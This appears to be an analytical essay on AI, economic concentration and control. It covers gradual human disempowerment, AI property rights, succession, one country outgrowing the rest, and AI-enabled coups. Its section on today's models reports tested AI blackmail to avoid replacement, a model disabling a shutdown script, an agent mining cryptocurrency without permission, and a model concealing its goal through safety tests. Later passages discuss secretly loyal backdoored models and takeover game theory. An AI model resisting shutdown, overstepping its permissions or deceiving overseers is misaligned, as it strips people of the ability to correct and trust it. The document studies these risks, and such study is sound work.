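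Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone, which would be good news for the ministry as long as it kept its control room. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection rates did not decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish study.

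Outside medicine, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested arithmetic and reading comprehension in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. People who had used AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. This shows that AI can quickly change how hard people try, but a skill practised for decades may be much more durable.

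The effect of AI on people's skills also seems to depend on how they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Their later performance depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 programmers, in which those who had AI help understood the code less well afterwards, especially if they had used it passively. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI use that replaces mental work from AI use that keeps people doing it.

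Engineers who rely on AI to write plans may lose the ability to write their own, and airlines face the same problem with autopilots. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew misread what was happening and stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude. A ministry could similarly have its engineers write their own plans once a week.

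None of these studies measures whether an organisation can resume a job after ten years without doing it, which is what the ministry would most need to know. The individual doctors kept doing colonoscopies, and the anatomy they examined did not change. The ministry's staff, by contrast, would face a grid they had never run, and many of the people who remembered the old one would have retired.

### Could aligned AI preserve people's influence?

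People can lose a skill and still keep control, just as most company directors oversee engineers whose jobs they couldn't do. An aligned AI could explain the options honestly and carry out whatever people choose, probably better than human officials would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that refusing to hand decisions to such an AI could be a grave mistake.

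Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, argued on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in 2024 that political opponents could each inspect and test an AI adviser and, if it passed, trust the same source about the likely effects of a policy. With good personal advisers, voters might also understand their government's actions better than they do now.

Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" (2019) gives a more general reason for optimism. The name comes from an argument about games, where a player can sometimes neutralise an opponent's best strategy by using it first. Christiano's assumption is that people with equally capable aligned AI could match anything an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the future. They wouldn't have to know yet what they wanted, because their AI could build up resources and protect them until people decided. If people started with 99% of the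 world's resources, they should end up with roughly 99%.

Christiano also listed ways the assumption could fail, including the possibility that aligned AI is harder to build. The assumption may still be fairly safe if this slows growth only slightly. Suppose that machines under human control start with 99% of industry but double only nine times for every ten times their rivals do. People would still have 98% after the rivals had doubled nine times, about enough to reach Type I, and 82% after 44 doublings, enough to reach the Sun's full output. But if human-controlled industry doubled only half as often as its rivals, its share would be about 0.002% by the time the rivals had doubled 44 times, so the assumption would be very unsafe.

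The law also protects owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages would disappear but argues that the income would go to the machines' owners, who would be human. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give people the money. Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, why owning all the AI wouldn't protect people enough. Duvenaud agreed that such protections were worth setting up, but he puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80%.

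AI could also make institutions easier to watch. From 2016, volunteers in Brazil used a program called Rosie to check the expense claims of members of Congress and publish suspicious ones. A better system could read every contract the energy ministry signed and test the grid AI's plans in a simulation. Those tests would restore much of the engineers' ability to judge a plan, though not their ability to run the grid. Governments could use the same technology to watch their citizens, so it might weaken voters as easily as help them.

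Kulveit and colleagues answered some of these arguments in online discussions. They expect most AI systems to serve organisations rather than individuals, and they think organisations are less loyal to people than they appear. Even a chief executive often does what the company needs to grow, because the board would otherwise replace them. An AI that perfectly served the energy ministry would pursue cheap, reliable power and might treat the minister's interference as a risk.

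Today's systems give this answer some support. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank OpenAI's instructions above those of businesses that build products with the models, and the businesses' instructions above the user's. Under such rules, a user can get good advice but has no representative whose only duty is to them. Defenders of the argument also doubt that advice would be enough. An adviser could correctly warn people that they needed to reform their government, then refuse to help because the only effective methods were illegal.

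Critics doubt that the people at the top would lose control in this way. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states would want honest advice, would learn that they were about to lose power, and could agree among themselves to prevent it. It therefore expects extreme concentration of power among people rather than the disempowerment of everyone. It puts the chance that all humans lose power despite solved alignment at about a tenth of the chance of either such concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

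That reply is convincing about presidents and chief executives, who have the means and motive to protect themselves, but much less so about everyone else. A citizen who can no longer influence the energy ministry has lost control whether its AI or a small group of owners now controls it. The critique acknowledges this and argues that markets and competition could concentrate power even if no one set out to seize it.

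The critique also argues that a gradual process would give people time to notice the problem and use AI to fix it. But if industry doubled every year, the ministry could go through all four stages in two or three parliamentary terms. A budget cut removed the last alternative, so the process might never look like an emergency.

After its objections, the critique presents one version of the scenario as the most plausible. In this version, about twenty companies compete to sell AI that isn't trying to seize power but isn't fully truthful. Most customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on honest AI use it more cautiously, start fewer companies and control a shrinking share of the economy. Everyone else gradually comes to think it acceptable, or even admirable, for AI systems to spend part of the world's resources on their own aims.

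## Whether AI systems would hold resources for themselves

In the scenarios so far, AI systems work for someone, even if that person has stopped checking what they do. AI systems might also work for themselves. They could take resources against people's wishes, earn them if the law let machines own property, or receive them from people who thought it right to hand them over.

### Why almost any goal needs energy

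An AI system could seek a star's worth of energy without valuing energy for its own sake. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, and finding more always takes more computing, so the system could use any amount of energy.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would tend to protect itself, stop anyone from changing its goals and acquire resources, unless its designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Even a system with a harmless goal could therefore do harm. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable system won't necessarily care about people. He also argued that systems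 with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring energy and materials, because these help with nearly everything.

Some goals need much less energy than others. A system whose only goal was to keep one building warm could do it with a few kilowatts, although it might still use more power to guard against interruptions to the heating.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found a tendency to preserve those desires, as Bostrom expected, and to leave less to chance, but no general tendency to gather resources. One critic replied that his models contain no choice like gathering resources for later use, so they can hardly show whether an agent would do it. Gallow also found a tendency to keep options open, and since owning a power station keeps many options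 open, his results may support Bostrom's view more than he allows.

Companies train an AI on human writing and reward it for being helpful. That could give it much safer goals than goals chosen at random, or it could just make it good at seeming helpful.

Today, an AI system that seized a data centre would soon need people to supply electricity, repair the cooling and make new chips. Once robots ran the mines, chip factories and power plants, such a system could operate without people.

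The danger to people would depend partly on how far the expansion had gone. An AI that controlled the whole Sun would give up very little by leaving the Earth to people, so it could do so even if it cared about them only slightly. The most dangerous period would probably come earlier, while the AI's industry was still on Earth and competed with farms and cities for land, sunlight and the limited amount of heat that the planet can shed.

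### What today's models have done

Researchers have repeatedly seen models resist control in tests. In 2025 Anthropic put models in charge of email at an invented company, where messages revealed that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and other companies' models often did the same. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, but Claude attempted blackmail more often when its output described the situation as real rather than a test.

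Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported the same year that OpenAI's o3 model often disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. When researchers at Google DeepMind then told the model clearly that the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting, so it had apparently been trying to finish its task.

ROME, an agent that Alibaba was training, came closer to acquiring resources. Its developers reported that it opened a connection to an outside computer and used their chips to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. They treated this as a side effect of training and did not describe any plan it had for the money.

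Salib and Goldstein also describe a study in which Claude decided to hide its true goal until it had passed its safety tests, but Anthropic had built that version to be misaligned. Even the real break-ins of 2026 don't prove that the agents had aims of their own, because an agent can break into a computer to complete the job its users gave it.

Models can clearly deceive people, resist shutdown and use resources without permission. But none of the cases that show this involved a model keeping an aim of its own for months, across many separate tasks, and collecting resources to serve it. That is only mildly reassuring, because a system that was good at this would try to hide it.

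### The case for letting AI own property

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, start from the fact that an AI system belongs to the company that made it. A company that finds its AI partly misaligned will want to shut it down or retrain it. An AI that can plan ahead will expect this and has a reason to act first. In their model, each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means permanently stopping the other from pursuing its goals.

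| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are only illustrative. The AI and people each get more by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably help either. People would have to give something up to honour it, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it later.

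Contracts let humans and AIs trade, which makes both sides better off. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use on its own goal. It would need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who damaged it, but companies already have such rights without being human. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, more than either could get from a successful attack.

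Past trades, however, give nobody a reason to keep the peace. An AI that had traded 1,667 times could keep its profits and attack anyway. The expected value of future trade is a better test. Call that value V, and suppose each side thinks the other will keep the peace with probability p. Trading is then better than attacking if

pV > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

| Future trades each side expects | Value to each side (V) | How sure each must be that the other won't attack |
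|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Attacking is better regardless |
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

Property rights make peace possible but do not guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack remains stable if both sides expect it, but they think laws would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

They also suggest that if future gains counted for less than present ones, peace would just take more trades, but more trades would not always be enough. If each trade has a fixed chance of being the last, the expected value of all the trades is 3 divided by that chance. When the chance is above 0.06%, trade is worth less than 5,000, however long it might last. The argument works only if people will have something to sell more or less indefinitely.

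### What people could sell

Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that an AI better than people at everything might still hire them. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she does better to pay an accountant $300 and spend the time earning $500. Likewise, the AI might hire people to maintain its servers and save its scarce chips for more valuable work. The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy too. It would then do best to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

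A civilisation climbing the Kardashev scale could easily run short of energy, since electricity was the slowest-growing important industry in Binder's build-out. At 1 kilowatt per AI worker, the 2.3 kilowatts an average person now uses would run two AI workers, each doing a person's job around the clock. Salib and Goldstein reply that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and then run short of chips. But self-copying factories could turn energy and raw materials into more chips, so that shortage might not last either.

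A commenter on an online version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* concluded that people who lost every economic competition, including on the cost of staying alive, could survive only through benevolence. But they could also live off their investments if AIs that owned property respected human property rights. Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks these AIs might do so to protect a system they also relied on, but only if they would lose more than they gained by switching to another system. AIs that coordinated well could agree to recognise property rights only for AIs.

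Peace wouldn't guarantee people a large share either. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so it would reject any peace deal that offered less. If the AI side instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1%, people could expect about 5% from fighting, and the AI side would reject any deal that gave them more than 6%. Still, 5% of a Type I civilisation's power is 26 times what humanity uses today.

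AI systems that own property might also grow richer faster than people by saving more, like the investors in the earlier example who reinvested almost everything. At the same growth rates, AI systems that began with 1% of industry would own half of it in about 17 years.

Copying is a separate problem because it would increase an AI owner's share of anything that governments hand out per person, such as votes. It wouldn't make the owner richer at once, since the copies would have to share its wealth or earn their own. But if one AI had a vote, and its numbers doubled every day, it and its copies would outnumber human beings after 33 days. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely, along with rights to privacy and self-improvement. They take no firm position on votes, but AI owners with enough political influence could take people's property legally.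 For instance, a high tax on land would slowly force out anyone who had savings but no earnings.

People would also have to enforce these limits on machines they could barely audit. Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI might use years of peaceful trade to become too powerful to resist. They still think property rights would reduce the danger overall, because conflict is almost certain in their model without such rights. Much of their argument depends on that assumption. If developers can align AI systems, or keep control of those they fail to align, granting property rights would give away resources for very little added safety.

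### What the law says now

American law treats AI systems as property and gives them no rights. Several states have also ruled out legal personhood for them in advance. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and a bill that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed by 94 votes to 2. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts Tennessee as a fourth state with such a law, and describes the main motives as religious belief, child safety and keeping humans accountable for harm. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals, and Utah's denies it to plants and the weather.

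The Ohio Legislature's *H.B. 469*, as introduced, would bar AI systems from owning or controlling property of any kind. Anything they appeared to own would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating them. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that a Missouri bill would also prevent AI from owning property.

The Ohio bill would also bar AI systems from managing companies. That could close a loophole, because the legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American law might let software control a company with no human members. The company would own its assets, but the software would decide what to do with them.

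A later legislature could repeal laws like these, so The Regulatory Review overstates its objection that they close the question permanently. The laws may also matter less in practice than they appear to, because if only an AI knew the password to a cryptocurrency account, it would control the money regardless of who legally owned it.

### Whether AI could deserve a share

If some AI systems had interests of their own, banning them from owning resources could be unjust. A being that can suffer, or whose life can go well or badly, has a moral claim on others, and it's hard to see why being made of silicon would change that. Nobody knows whether any AI system is such a being. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for a moral claim or whether a being must also feel pleasure or pain, and scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. According to The Regulatory Review,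 Anthropic calls the moral status of its model "deeply uncertain".

An AI with real interests might also struggle to convince anyone that it has them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* predicts that people will treat requests for autonomy or property as signs of dangerous aims. Developers might then train their models not to make such requests, which would remove some of the evidence without settling whether the models have real interests.

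Even if AI systems deserved some resources, people would have to decide how much to give them. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggested in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that some digital minds might get far more wellbeing out of each unit of resources than humans can. Simply maximising total wellbeing would then mean giving those minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom point out that giving them 99.99% and people 0.01% would be almost as good by that measure, and could still make people extremely rich. Whether it would depends on how much energy the civilisation has. At the Sun's full output, 0.01% is two billion times humanity's present energy use, but at Type I it is only about a twentieth of present use.

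Shares based on the number of minds would be easy to abuse. A company could build billions of AI systems that wanted resources and then claim to speak for them.

### Arguments for and against succession

Others would willingly let AI take humanity's place. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and wrote in *Robot* (1999) that humanity should give them every advantage and bow out once it could no longer contribute.

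Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no unified government or shared view that could prevent it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will then gain resources and power over time. The last step is doubtful even among people, since the most intelligent don't usually own or rule the most. Even if Sutton is right that succession will happen, his argument doesn't show that people should welcome it.

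The economist Robin Hanson agrees with part of this view. He argues that our biological descendants would also develop values we'd dislike, so it makes little sense to insist that artificial ones keep ours. But he doesn't ask people to give up their property. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he wrote that it matters more for robots to obey the law than to share human values. His version of succession would therefore closely resemble Salib and Goldstein's trading economy, and would have the same weakness if AIs that own property stopped needing human customers.

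The comparison with children is limited because children usually inherit when their parents die, whereas machines that took over within decades would displace billions of living people who had never agreed to it. The few people who ran AI companies would have no right to make that choice for everyone else. The machines might also have no experiences at all, in which case a civilisation with the power of a star would contain nobody who benefited from it.

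The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a more general loyalty to our own species in *The Human Prejudice*. He thought people could reasonably take humanity's side without first proving that humans matter more from a neutral point of view. That would justify people in protecting themselves and the Earth, but it gives them a much weaker claim to every other planet and all of the Sun's energy.

A better reason to wait is that people could hand over resources later but probably couldn't get them back. But if AI systems already have interests, people would go on using them without regard for those interests in the meantime. Together, these points favour protecting AI systems from mistreatment early, while delaying any large or permanent transfer of resources until people know more about the systems that would receive them.

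### Who would have control

The table applies the four questions about control to each outcome. It splits the moral route into a limited grant and full succession because their results are very different.

| Outcome | Decision authority | Title | Benefit | Revocable by people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over | AI systems | People, on paper | AI systems' goals | No |
| The law lets AI own property | Each owner, under laws that people make at first | Divided between people and AI | Both, roughly in line with what they own | Yes, while people can still enforce the law |
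| People grant AI a limited share | AI within its share, people elsewhere | Divided | Both | Perhaps, but taking the share back could be unjust |
| Willing succession | AI systems | AI systems | AI systems, and people if the AI allows it | No |

Legal ownership could change from the second outcome into something close to the fourth without anyone choosing succession. If AI owners came to hold most of the industry, they would also pay most of the taxes that fund the judges and police who were supposed to enforce the limits on them. Legislators who wanted to keep the power to revoke AI property rights would have to use or renew it well before then.

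## Whether one country or group could outgrow everyone else

AI systems that saved more than people could come to own most of an economy without taking anything by force, and a country might outgrow the rest of the world in the same way. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls speculative and tentative, explains how. If he is right, one government could end up with nearly all the world's output, and presumably most of its energy, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms.

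### Why size could start to matter

Today a large economy doesn't outgrow a small one just because it is large. Suppose two economies produce 60 and 40, and both grow by 5% a year. Both double about every 14 years, so the larger one still has 60% of their combined output a century later.

Under superexponential growth, the larger economy would also grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

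Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is time in years and k is the strength of the feedback. An economy on this path always grows at a rate of k times its current output. If k is 0.001, the two economies start out growing at 6% and 4% a year. After 15 years they produce

60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600 and 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100

The larger economy now has 86% of the total and is growing six times as fast as the smaller one. Less than two years later, the formula breaks down because it gives the larger economy infinite output. By then the smaller economy has reached only 120.

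Both economies follow the same growth path, but the smaller one is 8 years and 4 months behind. That delay makes the leader about a fifth larger if output doubles every 30 years, and more than 300 times larger if it doubles every year.

All this depends on growth speeding up. In Binder's calculation, though, technology stays fixed and an automated economy settles at a steady growth rate whatever its size. If two otherwise equal countries both doubled their output every year but one began two years earlier, it would end up four times as large, and its share of their combined output would stay at 80%. To reach 99%, it would need either a head start of nearly seven years or technology that kept improving as its output grew.

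### Trade and supply chains

Countries that trade freely grow more like one economy than several, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded with each other but not with it, its share would fall to under 5% in 12 years under Davidson's formula with the same k. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to keep its share without trading with the rest.

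Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and if American output rose eightfold compared with everyone else's, the United States would have 73%. The comparison is loose, because Britain took four centuries and could sell to an outside market many times its own size, which a country with a quarter of world output can't do. Davidson also points out that the United States and its allies already have more than half of world output. On his figures they have 50.5%, so losing even Australia would take them below the threshold.

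No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips are made with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly half of the world's advanced AI chips. A sudden end to trade would reduce output everywhere. Davidson imagines that output falls to a third of its previous level in every country, which leaves each country's share of world output unchanged. If the leader's output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. He thinks a government that wanted to dominate might accept this loss, separate its economy gradually to soften it, or threaten separation to get better terms.

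The losses might not be equal, though. If a country with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it and the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would have equal output. Suppliers could therefore have bargaining power. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with Gultasli, Davidson suggests that European governments could use ASML to demand access to American AI, and might consider turning to China if the United States refused.

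### How fast others could copy

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that the leader has to invent new technology, while everyone else can copy it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the 20th century, partly by adopting existing methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1 helped competitors, because it included a graph showing how performance rose as the model used more computing to answer.

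The leading country's own companies would spread much of the growth to other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to use their existing factories to build better robots. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so most of the new robots might be too, and they would build the next generation there. Competition between AI companies could leave much of the profit with the German firms. A single American AI company could charge more, but the robots would still be in Germany, where the government could tax them.

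When an American company sells to a foreign buyer, both benefit, but the sale also helps the buyer's country learn how to make the product. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its companies to make some of their most profitable sales. That would make Americans poorer for a time in return for a larger share of the world economy later. Davidson doubts that a government would do this to friendly democracies, and many Americans would object on principle.

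How much copying matters depends on how long it takes relative to the economy's doubling time. The table shows the leader's share of output if two countries are identical except that one is behind.

| How far behind the follower is | Output doubles every 30 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50.3% | 59% | 98.5% |
| 1 year | 50.6% | 67% | 99.98% |
| 5 years | 53% | 97% | Almost 100% |

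AI could speed up copying as well as invention. If copying a new robot always took engineers five years, a yearly doubling would make the follower almost irrelevant, but a country with AI nearly as good as the leader's could take the robot apart and work out how to build it much faster. If only the leader had such AI, followers would finish their copy long after the original was obsolete. The leader could also keep its secrets better once AI systems had replaced most of the people who might leak them. The outcome depends heavily on whether followers can get good AI, which is why governments restrict exports of AI chips.

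Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A later claim on resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent.

Members of a winning bloc might also worry about being excluded next. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them trade only with one another until the other 49 no longer matter. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. After seven rounds, only two people would be left. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first round. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that within one country the government could stop part of the economy from breaking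 away. The second reply works only if nobody has captured the government.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, studied the same problem with a computer model. By a decisive economic advantage he means a lead that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up. His model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have to run it on and, in some cases, how much other capital they have. Together, these gaps determine the gap in income per person.

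When hardware is plentiful, the model comes down to two equations:

change in quality gap = λx × quality gap + β × use gap

change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + λz × use gap

Here β measures how much companies learn from using AI, and ρ measures how much better AI leads people to use it more. The two λ terms are normally negative, because followers copy the leader's technology and its use of AI eventually levels off. In that case, the lead grows by itself if

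β × ρ > λx × λz

In one of Sytsma's scenarios, AI progress slows. Both λ terms are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so the left side is 0.005, the right side is about 0.06, and the gap closes. In another, both λ terms are −0.2 but β and ρ are 0.9. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the lead keeps growing even though followers copy quickly.

Scarce hardware can reverse the result. In one scenario with moderate values (0.08 against 0.02), the lead would grow if hardware were plentiful. With scarce hardware, the leader can't use all the AI it wants to, and the gap eventually closes. But if the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and power, it can relieve its own shortage while the follower's continues. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. He combines plentiful or scarce hardware with fast or slow investment to get four cases.

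| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment responds quickly** | The lead grows if use and improvement reinforce each other faster than followers catch up | The lead grows if the leader's income relieves its shortage faster than followers catch up |
| **Investment responds slowly** | The same condition applies, but incomes take longer to diverge | The lead can grow through slow rounds of income, hardware, use and improvement |

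A lead can also grow in any of the four cases if better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. This feedback, often called an intelligence explosion, makes λx positive.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start ranged from 3 to 24 months. The counts below are calculated from the percentages he reports.

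| Result after 20 years | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence: the system tends back to parity | 844 | 21% |
| Divergence, with the leader less than 100 times as rich | 1,132 | 28% |
| Divergence, with the leader at least 100 times as rich | 2,024 | 51% |

Of the 2,024 extreme runs, 1,942 involved an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware caused another 80, and the loop between use and improvement caused only 2. "Divergence" is a strong word for the runs in the middle row, because the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

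These shares are weak evidence of how likely each outcome is, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew it evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so about 2,500 runs, or five-eighths, had an intelligence explosion from the start. In the model, any positive λx guarantees that the lead grows. Among the other 1,500 or so runs, more than half converged and only about one in 18 became extreme. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion unlikely could use the same model to predict that most leads would fade.

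The upper limit of 0.5 is questionable for the same reason. Sytsma starts from an estimate that progress in AI software is equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and supposes automated research would make this four times as fast. He then assumes that half of the gain affects technology in general and a quarter of that survives copying, which gives 0.53. This figure is the speed at which the leader would pull ahead, but the model seems to use it as the rate at which that speed compounds. Even a steady advantage of 0.53 would open a hundredfold gap in technology in about nine years, so the top of the range would be extreme either way. The ranges also allow for unprecedented self-improvement while limiting copying to roughly historical speeds. At λx = −0.3, followers need more than two years to close half of a gap, and AI might let them do it much faster.

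A longer head start made the results more extreme but hardly changed how many runs converged, because in the model the strength of the feedback determines whether a gap grows, whatever its starting size.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" means restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, and "ecosystem containment" means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how many of the runs that would otherwise have become extreme stayed below a hundredfold gap.

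| Follower's response | Without an intelligence explosion | With an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 30% | 3% |
| Medium denial | 67% | 6% |
| Strong denial | 93% | 12% |
| Strong containment | 19% | 1% |

Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped, and in runs with an intelligence explosion, very early strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength, but his results support this more clearly with an intelligence explosion than without one. Without one, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at the fivefold gap it was three times as successful as weak denial. The results without an intelligence explosion also come from only about 80 runs.

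The policies do poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because of the effect sizes Sytsma chose for them. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, which is too little to make it negative in most of the runs where it is positive. A policy that stopped the leader's AI research would have a much larger effect, though it might start a war.

The model's most important assumption is that people can control AI. If the leading country's AI stopped obeying it, the country might outgrow its rivals and still lose power to its own systems. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that decisive advantages remain possible, although additional AI tends to add less while people are still important to production. Sytsma leaves out war and new alliances, and models trade between the blocs only in a very general way.

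### How the two models compare

Davidson argues that a country with less than half of world output can't outgrow the rest of the world by cutting itself off, however good its AI is to begin with. Sytsma's model has no such threshold, because it compares income per person and doesn't allow the follower to gain by trading with third countries. In his model, a small country could pull far ahead in income per person, but a hundredfold lead would give it 99% of the two countries' combined output only if their populations were equal.

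In both models, copying by followers is the main limit on a leader's advantage. Davidson treats copying largely as a political choice, since governments can permit or forbid their companies to sell technology. Sytsma fixes the rate of copying in each run, so followers can't speed it up once they see the danger. Sytsma's model is more useful for showing how a lead could grow without an intelligence explosion, and Davidson's for showing what other countries could do about it. Neither gives a reliable probability that one country will end up with nearly everything.

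An economic advantage does not imply an ability to coerce other countries, as Sytsma says. The American economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's and vastly larger than North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either, because both have nuclear weapons. But a country with 99% of world output might eventually learn to find and destroy its rivals' missiles, or move so much industry off the Earth that a nuclear attack could no longer cripple it. Its rivals would have good reason to act before then, while their nuclear threats still worked.

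### How AI could make a coup easier

A country's lead would in effect belong to whoever ran its government. Davidson also thinks a group that had seized power would be more likely than an elected government to try to outgrow the rest of the world, since it could order companies to stop selling technology abroad.

So far, people have needed a lot of help to seize power. When Wolfgang Kapp occupied Berlin with rebel troops in March 1920, civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money and workers went on strike. He gave up within days. In April 1961 a group of French generals took control of Algiers, but many conscripts refused to follow them after hearing President de Gaulle's appeal on the radio. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the Soviet hardliners' coup collapsed on its third day.

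In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove the need for such people. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI companies are the most likely to attempt a coup, even in established democracies. A president might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obeyed only the president, and each replacement could look like an ordinary efficiency measure. Officials today can question an unlawful order or delay carrying it out, as Davidson told Gultasli, but these AI systems would obey it.

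An AI could also be secretly loyal to one person. Engineers at an AI company might train a model to serve the company's chief executive but behave normally until it received a signal. If the army bought that model for its drones, the generals would believe they were in command. The model could pass its loyalty on to later systems if it helped train them. Buying AI from several independent companies would make this harder, because a plotter would have to corrupt all of them.

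Finally, a few people could have sole access to the best AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. This can happen for good reasons. For example, Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model from wide release in 2026 because it was unusually good at hacking. That made criminal misuse less likely but left a powerful tool with fewer people. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing such systems among several groups that can monitor one another.

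Some AI-enabled coups would not need soldiers. Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025) describes three routes: taking over an existing army, building a private army of machines, and dismantling checks and balances after winning an election. The last could be the hardest to resist, because it might happen without anyone ever being clearly asked to join a coup.

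Soldiers' refusal to obey orders has never been a complete protection. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the government sent other units. AI could be a better safeguard than people if developers trained it to refuse unlawful orders, since every copy would refuse and would have no family for a government to threaten. But somebody would have to decide which orders were unlawful, and whoever could retrain the systems could remove the refusal.

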